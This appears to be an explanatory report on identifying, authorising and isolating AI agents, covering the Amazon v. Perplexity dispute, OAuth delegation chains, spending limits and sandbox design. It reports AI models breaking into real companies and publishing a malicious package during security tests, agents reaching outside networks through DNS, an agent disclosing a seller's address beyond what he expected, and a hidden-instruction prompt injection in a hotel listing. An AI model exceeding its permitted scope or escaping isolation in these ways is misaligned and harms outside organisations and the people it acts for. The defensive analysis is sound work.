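Tying a token to a private key does not prevent lending either. An operator could lock the key in a security chip and still run a service that signs whatever its customers submit. The signatures would correctly identify the operator's key but not the customer behind each request.

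Cryptography also doesn't limit how many identities one operator can have. Creating a key pair costs nothing, and a domain name costs a few dollars, so signatures would not have shown whether each of Moltbook's groups of similarly named agents had one owner or many. To count operators, a platform has to ask for something scarcer, such as a company registration, a payment card or a deposit. People can buy or borrow these too, but requiring them makes it more expensive to run many false identities.

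An agent is hardest for a platform to identify when it works inside a person's logged-in browser and doesn't declare itself. Loosemore explains that the service may receive the same cookies, account details and device signals as it would from the person. Software that analyses behaviour may sometimes detect automation, but it cannot reliably establish what the person authorised. Loosemore advises services to treat a valid login as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human performed the action. He recommends safeguards on the action itself, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation for anything unusual, a receipt and a way to undo the result.

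This is good advice, largely because these limits work whether or not the service has spotted the agent. The confirmation request should go to the person by a separate route, because the agent can approve its own purchase if the request appears in the same browser window. Confirmation requests should also be rare, because people who receive them constantly learn to approve them without reading, a problem that NIST calls consent fatigue.

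### Amazon v. Perplexity

The best-known dispute over undeclared agents concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet includes an Assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. It takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. According to SCC Online, Perplexity chose not to send a user-agent string that would have shown when the Assistant was active. Amazon said the string would have let it block the Assistant.

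Amazon tried to block it anyway. According to the complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and Perplexity released an update that got around it within 24 hours. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and its Californian counterpart.

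On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in northern California granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, holding that it probably needed Amazon's permission as well as the user's. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that she also ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the injunction while it considered the case.

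On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The court concluded that the user had, with the Assistant's help. Perplexity's servers communicated only with the user's computer, never directly with Amazon's. The court also worried that the opposite reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for helping Perplexity gain access, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

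The court ruled only on "access" under the two anti-hacking laws, at a preliminary stage and for this particular product. It did not decide whether an agent must identify itself. Cooley notes that the result might be different for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose maker's servers contact the website directly, and that a website could still sue for breach of its terms of service. The ruling also shows that legal and technical attribution can differ. In law, the user accessed the store, although Perplexity's servers sent the instructions for each step on the page, so an investigator would want records from both the user and Perplexity.

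The Ninth Circuit left its decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then changed its approach, relying on contract law in an amended complaint of 21 September and accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, as Constantin reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

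The day before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords and uses them from secure storage. The block suggests that a large platform can sometimes recognise an agent that does not identify itself, though a smaller site may be unable to.

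Perplexity argues that Amazon is trying to suppress a rival product that threatens its advertising and upselling. Whether or not this is true, an agent's maker has a reason not to declare it to a competitor's platform, because declared agents are easier to block. Platforms that want agents to declare themselves will probably have to offer something in return, such as reliable access or faster ways to get information. Flanagan gives the second of these as one reason to identify agents.

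### The privacy objection

Flanagan worries that linked identifiers could expose more than websites and data brokers already track, because an agent's requests can also reveal what the person was trying to achieve and which decisions they were willing to hand over. If someone used agents to look for affordable housing, manage an illness and work out whether they can afford to retire, a shared identifier would let the services involved combine their data on that person.

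One response is to use a different identifier with each service. The housing site and the pharmacy would each recognise the agent when it returned but could not match their records by its name. They might still match them by a payment card, email address or network address. Signatures tied to an operator's domain can also reveal who is using the agent. The domain of a company that signs for a hundred thousand customers reveals very little about any of them, but a personal domain used for an agent run at home effectively identifies the person running it.

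Another reply is to prove only the fact the service needs. A trusted issuer signs several facts about the agent or its user, and the agent later reveals just one, with a proof that it comes from the signed set. A wine shop could confirm that the buyer is over 18 without learning the buyer's name or date of birth. The agent must not show every shop the same signature from the issuer, because that signature would become an identifier too.

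A website can also admit an agent without recognising it. The IETF's July draft, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), proposes a system that would let websites separate wanted from unwanted traffic without tying a request to a particular sender. It also considers traffic that a site welcomes only up to a certain rate. Blind signatures are a long-established method for this kind of anonymous authentication. The agent's software generates a random number, disguises it mathematically and sends it to an issuer. The issuer signs the disguised number, and the software removes the disguise, leaving a valid signature on a number the issuer has never seen. When the agent presents the signed number to a website, the website and the issuer can't work out who obtained it, even together. The issuer can still control volume by signing only, say, a hundred numbers a day for each operator.

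Anonymous admission suits agents that read public pages, where the site mainly wants to avoid being overwhelmed. It works poorly for purchases and public posts, because an injured party could not trace the operator. A reasonable compromise for those is to show the platform a separate pseudonym for each operator, while an independent registrar holds the legal identity and releases it only through due process. The registrar would then hold the combined record that Flanagan worries about, so people would have to trust it to keep the record secure and refuse improper requests.

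### NIST's agent identity project

In a February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues, NIST asked the public what counts as strong authentication for an AI agent, how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and whether an agent's identity should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. The paper lists candidate standards, including OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM, but does not propose a new system for agents. SCIM is an existing standard for creating and removing identities across many systems, so it could help an organisation cancel all of an agent's accounts at once.

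Comments closed on 2 April. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme note for a November talk, Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). In an August post that draws on the comments and partly addresses authentication, NIST advises organisations to replace permanent keys with short-lived tokens that carry narrow permissions and work only at a named service, and to use methods such as DPoP against theft. These tools already exist, so platforms have little reason to wait for the project before adopting them.

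The post is more tentative about consumers' agents, since a business has little control over how a customer's agent identifies itself. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at agent credentials that would be tied to a user's identity, but NIST says this work is at an early stage. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords with their agents unless the secure method is also easy.

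The November programme note still listed the demonstration project as planned. The project will start with agents inside enterprises, so the operator of an open platform will have to adapt the results to agents it does not control.

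## Recording on whose authority an agent acts

Keys and signatures can show which agent sent a request, but not whether anyone allowed it. In September 2026, Matt Robb let Meta's agent Muse handle an item he was selling on Facebook Marketplace. Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup without Robb realising that anyone was coming. It was known that Muse had done this, but Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, reported that Meta was investigating and that it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or acted on authorisation it already had.

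### When an agent logs in as its user

Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, have been able to sign in to websites with their users' saved logins since 2 December 2026. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the dot asks to sign in, the user checks the site's address and approves a saved login, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears its cookies. One approval can therefore cover many actions. If the dot orders something, the shop's records show an order from the customer's account, just as if the customer had placed it themselves.

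A shop may also be able to tell that an order came through ChatGPT by checking the request's signature. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, a help page written before the browser could sign in to sites, says that the browser signs its requests with Web Bot Auth and gives chatgpt.com as their source. Dots probably do the same, since OpenAI also calls their browser a "cloud browser". But the headers that OpenAI lists do not include the user's name or what the user allowed. Neither the signature nor the customer's session shows whether the customer wanted a $1,400 suite. Muse gives shops even less information, if Amazon is right that it does not identify itself while browsing.

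Both companies limit what their agents do alone. According to Xcelcor, OpenAI designed dots to ask before a payment or booking, and users must carry out the most sensitive actions themselves, such as transferring money. Meta says each Muse purchase needs separate approval, even if the user has connected the shop and saved a payment method (GeekRadar, *Meta launches Muse in the UK*, 2026). These rules may well prevent many unwanted purchases, but the shop doesn't automatically receive a copy of the approval, so in a dispute it would have to ask OpenAI or Meta for one.

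ChatGPT's connected apps leave a better record. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), written for business customers before dots came out, describes how each user signs in at the outside service and consents to specific permissions, such as reading a calendar. ChatGPT receives a token and never sees the password. The service can record that ChatGPT used the token, restrict what the token allows and cancel it without affecting the user's own login. ChatGPT can also present a certificate when it connects to a company's own tools, but OpenAI warns that the certificate only identifies ChatGPT and does not replace checks on the user's authority.

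### Delegated access, step by step

Suppose the traveller from the earlier example plans a cheaper trip, with $600 for a flight and a hotel, both sold on the marketplace. The travel company's main agent coordinates the work and passes the bookings to two sub-agents.

The coordinating agent's software first sends the traveller to the marketplace's sign-in page, which shows that the travel company's agent is requesting permission to book up to $600 of travel until 18:00 today. If the traveller agrees, the marketplace's authorisation server gives the coordinating agent a token with those limits. The agent never has the traveller's password, and it can't use the token to change the traveller's email address or read old bookings.

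The coordinating agent could simply pass this token to the hotel sub-agent. But the sub-agent would then have the full $600 and permission to buy flights, and the marketplace could not tell the two agents apart. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a better method, known as RFC 8693. The sub-agent's software sends the authorisation server two tokens. The subject token represents the party on whose behalf the agent will act, and the actor token represents the agent itself. The request can also specify where the agent will use the new token and which permissions it needs. The server validates both tokens, applies its own policy and issues a new token, whose contents might look like this:

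```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.marketplace.example",
  "aud": "https://bookings.marketplace.example",
  "exp": 1796479920,
  "sub": "traveller-4821",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "hotel_booking",
    "max_total": "350.00",
    "currency": "USD"
  }],
  "act": {
    "sub": "hotel-agent-1402",
    "act": {
      "sub": "coordinating-agent-7"
    }
  }
}
```

The first three fields give the server that issued the token, the service that may accept it and the expiry time. The expiry time is counted in seconds from the start of 1970 and corresponds to 14:12 UTC on 5 December 2026. The "sub" field identifies the traveller as the subject. The "act" field identifies the hotel sub-agent as the current actor, and the "act" field nested inside it identifies the coordinating agent, which held the authority before. A third hand-over would add another layer, with the earliest agent nested most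 deeply. The spending limit uses a separate OAuth extension because RFC 8693 provides only for a plain list of permissions. The marketplace has to define what "max_total" means and enforce it.

The actor token is optional. Without it, the server issues a token that names only the traveller, so the service can't distinguish the agent from the traveller. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation. It is still safer than sharing a password, because the server can limit the token's permissions and lifetime, but the service's records are just as ambiguous as when a dot logs in. Platform operators who want to know who acted should require the actor token.

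The server that exchanges tokens should also control who may become an actor. A subject token can include a field called "may_act", which names a party that is allowed to act for the subject. If the traveller's token names only the travel company's hotel agent, another agent that obtains the token cannot exchange it under its own name. This field is optional too. A server that validates the subject and actor tokens separately, without checking that they belong together, might combine tokens from unrelated tasks and record a hand-over that never happened.

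### Why earlier actors do not decide access

Jones and colleagues require a service to consider only the top-level fields of the token and the current actor when it decides whether to allow a request. Earlier actors are "informational only". So the marketplace may refuse the booking because the token has expired or because it does not trust the hotel sub-agent, but not because the token lists the coordinating agent as an earlier actor.

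Under the rule, the booking service can't use the nested name to turn away the sub-agent, even if the marketplace has banned the coordinating agent for fraud. The authorisation server has to enforce the ban by refusing to exchange the coordinating agent's token. That is easy when one company runs both, but much harder when the token comes from another company's server.

The rule is still sensible, because the nested names are weak evidence. The server normally signs the token as a whole, but RFC 8693 doesn't require each agent to sign its own hand-over. A service that reads "coordinating-agent-7" therefore relies on the server having recorded the history correctly. An investigator can use the name as a lead, then look for the coordinating agent's own record of the task.

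Several IETF drafts from 2026 try to make the chain more reliable. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that RFC 8693 has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating the chain over successive exchanges. It proposes six profiles. Some disclose the whole chain, while others disclose only part of it or only the current actor, which might suit a travel company that would rather not show every hotel how it organises its agents. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses a more basic problem. Different types of token have no consistent way to represent the acting party or to record what type of entity it is. These drafts are all proposals, so a platform that receives tokens from several companies cannot yet assume that their chains mean the same thing.

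### Dividing $600 between two sub-agents

Authority should shrink at each hand-over, with each agent receiving less money, fewer permitted actions and less time than the one before it. The traveller allowed $600 of travel until 18:00. The coordinating agent passes on $350, for hotels only, until 14:12. If the hotel sub-agent starts a helper to reserve a room, it might pass on $100 for a deposit at one named hotel, valid for two minutes. An attacker who hijacked the helper would then gain at most $100.

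RFC 8693 allows this narrowing but does not require it. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), another IETF draft, notes that often only the issuer's policy prevents a later agent from having more authority than an earlier one, and an outside service can't verify this from the token. The marketplace can check its own server's work, but an airline that receives the marketplace's token sees a $250 limit with no proof that the traveller approved that much.

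Even when every token is narrowed correctly, the total can exceed $600. Suppose the coordinating agent doesn't know how the cost will split between the flight and the hotel, so it gives each sub-agent a limit of $400. If the flight sub-agent spends $380 and the hotel sub-agent spends $370, the traveller gets a bill for $750, even though every token was valid and every purchase was within its limit.

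| How the coordinating agent divides the $600 | Flight | Hotel | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares of $250 and $350 | $240 | $340 | $580 |
| A limit of $400 each | $380 | $370 | $750, which is $150 over budget |
| A shared balance of $600 | $380 | Refused at $370, since only $220 is left | $380, until the sub-agent finds a cheaper room |

Separate limits rule out overspending only if the sub-agents' limits, plus anything the coordinating agent spends itself, add up to no more than $600. But fixed shares can block purchases that the total budget would cover. If the hotel sub-agent's limit is below $380, it can't book a $380 room even when the flight costs only $180 and the whole trip would cost $560. A shared balance avoids this problem but needs a central record. The marketplace must also check the balance and deduct the price in a single step. Otherwise, it could approve both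 sub-agents' purchases against the same $600, even if together they cost more.

A limit on a single token needs a running total for the same reason. If the marketplace only compares each booking with $350, the hotel sub-agent can book three rooms at $300 each. In *Agent Control Protocol*, Fernandez (2026) tested this kind of failure with 500 financial transfer requests, each acceptable on its own. A check that looked at each request in isolation approved all 500. When the same scoring also took earlier requests into account, the check approved two automatically, began escalating after three actions and refused outright after eleven. This result was nearly certain, since a check that doesn't keep a record of earlier requests can't count them, but many services do check permissions one request at a time.

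Fernandez also found that when approvals were counted separately for each agent, several agents sending similar requests for the same resource got two approvals each. Ten agents would therefore get twenty, and an operator who can create agents freely could raise the total by creating more. An earlier version of the system counted more broadly, adding up each agent's activity across different tasks, but frequent harmless requests in one task could then block a legitimate request in another. For spending, it makes sense to count against the traveller's grant of $600, whichever agents draw on it.

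If the flight comes from an airline's site and the room from the marketplace, neither seller can see the total. The travel company could track the balance, but both sellers would have to trust the company. A simpler solution is to require both sub-agents to use one card with a $600 limit, because the card issuer sees both charges.

### Withdrawing authority

At 14:05, the traveller cancels the permission. The marketplace revokes the coordinating agent's token, but the hotel sub-agent has a separate token that lasts until 14:12. Jones and colleagues explain that a token exchange is a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. Revoking the old token does not automatically revoke the new one, although a system may add this feature. Without it, the hotel sub-agent can keep booking for seven minutes after the traveller cancels.

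The marketplace can close this gap by giving every token derived from the traveller's consent the same grant number and checking that number before each purchase. When the traveller cancels, the server marks the grant as revoked, and the tokens of the coordinating agent, both sub-agents and any helpers all stop working at once. Other companies that accept the tokens would have to check the grant with the marketplace or wait for the tokens to expire. Revoking the grant does not cancel a room that the sub-agent booked at 14:04.

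Revocation is cruder when an agent has logged in as its user. A dot's owner can sign it out of one site, or all of them, by clearing cookies in ChatGPT's settings. Disconnecting the password manager may not be enough, since the dot doesn't need the password again until its session expires. A user who no longer trusts the agent's software would have to end the session through the website, and many sites can only do this by signing out every device.

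### The confused deputy

An agent can misuse its authority even if every token is correct and current. In the confused deputy problem, someone gets a program to use its authority for their own ends. Norm Hardy, a computer scientist, named the problem in 1988. His example was a compiler, a program that turns code into runnable software. It had permission to write to the directory where its owners kept billing records, because it stored usage statistics there. Users could tell the compiler where to save debugging information. One user, who had no right to change the billing file, gave its name, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the file.

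Suppose the hotel sub-agent reads a listing that contains a hidden instruction for visiting agents to choose the $340 non-refundable room, and books it. The marketplace checks the token and correctly finds the right traveller, the right agent, permission to book hotels and a price below $350. The token records what the traveller allowed the agent to do, but not why the agent chose this room, so an investigator who looks only at the token would conclude that the traveller's agent made an ordinary purchase.

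Keeping the token away from the model does not solve this problem. According to OpenAI's whitepaper, ChatGPT's app system never puts credentials into the model's input, which makes it harder for a prompt injection to extract them. This is good protection against theft, but the attacker in the hotel example does not need to steal the token, because the sub-agent uses it for him.

One effective defence is to have the agent act with the authority of whoever made the request. In one of Shapira and colleagues' tests, an agent gave a stranger emails from its owner's mailbox. The mail service released them because the agent's credentials were valid. If the agent's software had requested a token with the stranger as the subject, the mail service would have refused, because the stranger had no right to the mailbox. This defence works when people send requests through accounts the software can recognise,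 but not when an instruction is hidden in a hotel listing, because the software doesn't identify the listing as the source of a request.

The other defence is to limit what the agent can do. OpenAI lets administrators restrict the inputs a model can give a tool. For example, an email tool can reject any recipient outside the company's domain. Ordinary software enforces the restriction, so an injected instruction to send files to a stranger fails however persuasive the text is. The traveller's token could similarly allow only refundable rooms in central Lisbon. The hidden sentence could still influence which of those rooms the agent chose, but the traveller could cancel the booking. However, tight limits require someone to know in advance what the agent will need, and people often use agents to avoid working this out.

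### Proposals for recording authority

Most proposals aim to replace "this account made the request" with a record that an outsider can check. They differ in who signs the record and how much it covers.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the related standard behind many "sign in with" buttons. It uses a token for the user, a token for the agent, and a delegation token that links the two and records what the user allows. A service could check all three before acting on a request. The paper also suggests translating users' plain-language permissions into precise rules for software. This would help with consent, but checking the signature would not reveal a mistranslated permission.

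In *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (October 2025), the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, recommends that agents act openly on behalf of users instead of impersonating them. The foundation considers existing standards adequate for simple cases in which one organisation controls the agents and the services, but not yet for chains of delegation across several organisations, which need more work. The IETF drafts of 2026 are attempts at that work, which suggests that the foundation's assessment was right.

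Payment companies have a narrower problem, since they need a record of one purchase. The Agent Payments Protocol, as Google introduced it in September 2025, uses signed statements called mandates. If the traveller is present, the seller prepares a cart with the exact room and price, and the traveller signs it on her own device. If she is away, she signs instructions in advance, such as to book a hotel in Lisbon for no more than $350, and the agent buys within them. The card network also receives a mandate showing that an agent was involved.

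A mandate is better evidence of what the traveller wanted than an ordinary token because she signs it, so the seller does not have to rely on the travel company's account. A signed cart also offers some protection against the confused deputy, since the traveller can see the non-refundable room and reject it. Signed instructions offer much less protection, because the hidden sentence can steer the agent to any room that fits them.

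Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, sets out three requirements in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026): a verifiable identity for each agent, limits set by the person it acts for, and a way to trace every action to that person, who can withdraw the authority at any time. He names Google's protocol and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent as contributions towards a shared standard. Agent payments are already live, and Mastercard's Agent Pay supports purchases in travel and retail. But Shikiar writes that all current deployments depend on the unresolved question of how to confirm that an agent is authorised and for whom. Live payments therefore do not show that sellers can check a signed mandate for each one.

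A seller dealing with a company's agent may care more about the company than about any individual. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the codes that identify companies in financial markets. A signed digital version of these codes, the vLEI, lets a company prove its identity online. In *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent*, McConvey (2026) reported in September on a GLEIF paper that applies the vLEI to agent payments to establish who sent an agent, what it can do and for how long. This would suit the travel company well but do little for someone running an agent at home, who has no company to identify.

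The broadest proposal is AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability), at the IETF, which builds on Kühlewind and Birkholz's plan to link the records of users, agents and services. Their design covers prompts, approvals and hand-overs, and recognises that authority can change during a task. If the traveller approves another $100 at 14:06, the token from 14:02 still shows the old limit, but a separate record of the change would explain why a $430 booking was legitimate. The design uses token exchange and other OAuth work, so it would inherit any ambiguity in how those tokens describe a delegation chain. It is meant to prove afterwards what happened, and blocking a bad purchase is out of scope.

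*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* is at an early stage. Kühlewind (2026) first requested a session on it in May, and the IETF declined on 6 July. The session took place in November at the IETF's San Francisco meeting, which Flanagan attended. Such sessions help participants decide whether to form a working group and do not approve a standard. Flanagan suspects that deciding when to use such mechanisms, and what information to send through them, will be at least as hard as developing them.

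| Proposal | What it records | What exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated delegation | The user, the agent and the permissions that link them | A research design built on widely used standards |
| OpenID Foundation paper | Recommends naming the user and the agent separately | Guidance, not a format for records |
| Payment mandates | The cart or instructions that the user signed | Company protocols and live agent payments, with a common standard still in development |
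| GLEIF's model | The organisation behind the agent and the authority it gave | Signed company credentials, with a proposal to use them for agent payments |
| AUDIT | Prompts, approvals, hand-overs, changes of authority and results | An individual draft with no formal standing at the IETF |

### Limiting the action itself

All these proposals need the agent, or the company behind it, to cooperate. A dot that logs in as its user may present no record of authority, and a hostile agent won't present one that shows it has exceeded its limits. The limits on actions that Loosemore recommends do not need this cooperation. He would have services apply them to anything that matters, even if the agent's permission looks valid. He notes that a hijacked agent, unlike a well-behaved one, won't stay within its permission.

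For the Lisbon trip, the marketplace could apply four such limits. It could cap the account's spending at $600 a day and require the traveller to confirm each non-refundable booking on her phone. It could also send her a receipt with the hotel, price and cancellation deadline, so that she learns of a bad purchase within minutes, and give her an hour to cancel for free. Together, these limits would have prevented the $750 trip and exposed the hotel listing's trick.

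Caps are the easiest limit to evade, because someone with twenty accounts has twenty caps unless the service also limits the total on each payment card. Caps also affect legitimate customers. A family booking four flights would quickly reach the $600 cap, and the service must either let them raise it, with a confirmation, or lose the sale.

Only some actions can be undone. The marketplace can cancel a room booking, but Meta could not take back Robb's address once a buyer had seen it. Services should ask for confirmation before an agent discloses personal information, deletes data or publishes something under the user's name, and can rely more on receipts and refunds for ordinary purchases. A rule that covered only purchases might not have helped Robb, because he was selling.

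Loosemore sees early payment schemes as evidence that signed instructions, restricted means of payment and proper records can work together, but he does not know whether the approach will transfer to benefits, health, housing or complaints. His doubt is reasonable because, although a bank can refund $340, a housing office can't easily restore a place on a waiting list after an agent has withdrawn the application.

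Limits of this kind can also supply the missing record of authority. If the traveller confirms a booking on her phone and the marketplace stores her answer along with the hotel, price and time, it has good evidence that she approved that purchase, whichever agent submitted it. The confirmation has to show her those details, because her answer to a message that says only "Allow this action?" is very weak evidence of what she agreed to.

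## Isolating agents from one another, from credentials and from the network

Suppose someone uses the travel company's marketplace key to cancel forty customers' hotel bookings. The company runs ten agents on one server, and all ten can read the file that contains the key. The marketplace's log records only the key, so any of the ten could have cancelled the bookings. If only the hotel sub-agent had been able to use the key, the same log entry would point to that sub-agent. Isolation therefore helps with attribution as well as protection, because it reduces the number of agents that could have taken an action.

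This reasoning depends on the boundary having held. It also has to account for people, since an administrator who can log in to the server can reach everything on it. And it identifies only the agent, not whoever wrote the text that prompted the agent to act.

On a shared platform, the operator does most of the isolating, because the agents run on the operator's machines. The platform can separate the accounts, messages and files it hosts, but it usually has to trust what the operator says about the rest.

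### Where the agent's code runs

Many agents write programs and run them. The hotel sub-agent might write a short script to sort 300 rooms by price, but a prompt injection in a listing might get it to write harmful code. Operators therefore run such code in a sandbox, an environment with limited access to the rest of the machine. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much they expose the host's kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and programs must go through it to open a file or a network connection.

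A container gives a group of programs its own view of the machine's files and processes but uses the host's kernel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on the container-management system Kubernetes, warns that a single flaw in that kernel is enough for code to escape. A user-space kernel, such as gVisor, is an ordinary program that handles the container's requests in place of the host kernel, so code in the container can reach much less of the host kernel. A lightweight virtual machine, or microVM, has its own kernel. *SideKernel* (2026) explains that an attacker inside one would have to break out of the virtual machine monitor, the host program that runs it.

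| Sandbox | What it shares with the host | Cost in recent reports |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The whole kernel | 44 ms to start, or 61 ms on a busy processor |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | The kernel, through far fewer kinds of request | 2 to 5 ms more per new connection, and 20 to 40% more overhead when reading files in sequence |
| MicroVM (Firecracker, Kata) | The hardware and the virtual machine monitor | A few hundred milliseconds to start, and more memory |

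The container figures come from *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) and the gVisor figures from *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a system for healthcare. The microVM start-up time is for Firecracker and comes from Ghosh's *Tracekit Box* (2026). These figures come from different machines, so they are only a rough guide. *Nanvix* (2026) compared several systems directly and found that its own design started about a hundred times faster than Firecracker booting Linux from scratch, but only 6 to 11 times faster than specialised systems such as gVisor. Firecracker therefore took roughly ten times as long to start as gVisor.

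Whether this delay matters depends on the job. *Caging the Agents* puts one model call at 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, so a 200-millisecond start barely affects a job with forty calls. But it would make the 50-millisecond Python script considered in *Sandlock* (2026) take five times as long. *Sandlock* also warns that gVisor can slow or break build tools that depend on subtle details of the kernel's behaviour.

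Memory is often the larger overhead. *ParaCell* (2026) measured memory use every second while the coding agent Claude Code worked on programming tasks, and found that demand rose and fell sharply. Virtual machines cannot easily keep up with such changes without wasting memory. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek uses several kinds of sandbox for training agents because no single kind suits every task. According to *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), containers run most of the software-engineering tasks, and Firecracker is available for tasks that need stronger isolation.

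A microVM is a sensible default for agents that read strangers' text and run code alongside other customers' agents. Amazon runs its customers' code in Firecracker microVMs for much the same reason. Each session should also have a new sandbox, because files left by one user can affect the next. Operators can keep a pool of sandboxes running so that users don't have to wait.

To test isolation between agents, an assessor can leave a harmless file and a small background program in one agent's sandbox, then look for them from another agent's sandbox. The assessor should look again after ending the session and starting one for a different user. The assessor can also check the kernel version inside the sandbox. If it matches the host's, what the operator's documents describe as a virtual machine may be a container.

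### What the network lets through

Agents in separate sandboxes may still be able to reach each other over a network. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents. One of them, mini-SWE-agent, runs each test in a separate Docker container. The researchers started two of these containers with the default settings, put a random marker in one and read it from the other. All three markers they tried arrived intact, because Docker had connected both containers to the same default network. The transfer failed when they switched off the receiving container's network, and also when they tried it in Harbor, a similar tool that gives each session its own network.

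An assessor can repeat this test in a few minutes without a model. The test should use the settings the agents actually run with, since those determine the result. The assessor should also try to contact their own outside server from inside the sandbox, using both a web request and a DNS lookup. DNS turns website names into numerical addresses, and filters often overlook it. Ghosh cites a September report by OpenAI that an agent in a training sandbox had reached an outside chatbot through DNS.

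The main options for network access are none, a list of approved sites, or open access with a log. Ghosh's system gives the microVM no network card. Every connection goes through a program on the host, which looks up the site's address itself and checks the site against a list. If the site isn't on the list, a person has two minutes to approve it. The program also refuses connections to private addresses, including those where cloud machines get their credentials.

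Such a program also helps with attribution, because it can record which sandbox opened each connection. Without that record, if ten agents reach a website through one shared address, the site's owner can't tell them apart, and the operator may not be able to either.

### Test environments that were not sealed

Between July and September 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models' task was to find a piece of secret data on a fictional company's machines. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, had noticed.

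In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and got into a database of customer-facing production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen real systems, probably all security scanners, installed it before PyPI removed it about an hour later. An internal research model broke into one company's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident, which happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

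After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the first three incidents. The two affected organisations it could reach at that point had not detected anything, so without Anthropic's transcripts, the break-ins might never have been discovered or traced to particular runs.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. In one experiment, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original run's actions one at a time, and asked whether each came from a real system. The copies judged that 79% did. In the original run, the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in its written reasoning for only about 1% of its actions.

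Telling the models that there was no internet access did not block any traffic, and it gave them a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. Investigators also should not rule out an agent because a diagram shows its sandbox as offline, since that label is not evidence that the sandbox was isolated. They need a network log or a test result from around the time of the incident.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company now asks its testing partners to block internet access by default, allow a connection only to the model, and verify these restrictions before every evaluation. Prompts should also state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of making claims about the environment that may be false.

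Instructions are a weak substitute for blocking the connection. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with a reminder of which systems were in scope, the model stopped in 90% of cases when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

Other companies have had similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had entered a real company's systems (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's model had done the same (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

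### Keeping keys away from the agent

If a key is inside the sandbox, any code the agent runs there can use it or send it elsewhere. A credential broker prevents this by holding the keys in a separate process and making approved calls for the agent. To book a room, the hotel sub-agent sends the broker a request without a key. The broker checks that this agent is allowed to make this kind of call, adds the key, sends the request to the marketplace and returns the response.

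Ghosh's system does this with placeholders. The agent sees a meaningless string where the key would be, and a program on the host replaces it with the real key, but only in one part of the request and only if the request is going to the site the key belongs to. The program also removes the key from the site's replies. Project Navi (2026), a company that responded to NIST's concept paper, proposed a related design that puts the untrusted agent, a hardened broker and a runner with greater privileges in three separate containers.

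When ten agents share one key, a broker can also record which agent made each request, even though the marketplace still receives only a single key. For this to work, each sandbox needs its own connection to the broker, because agents that only state their names in their requests can give another agent's name.

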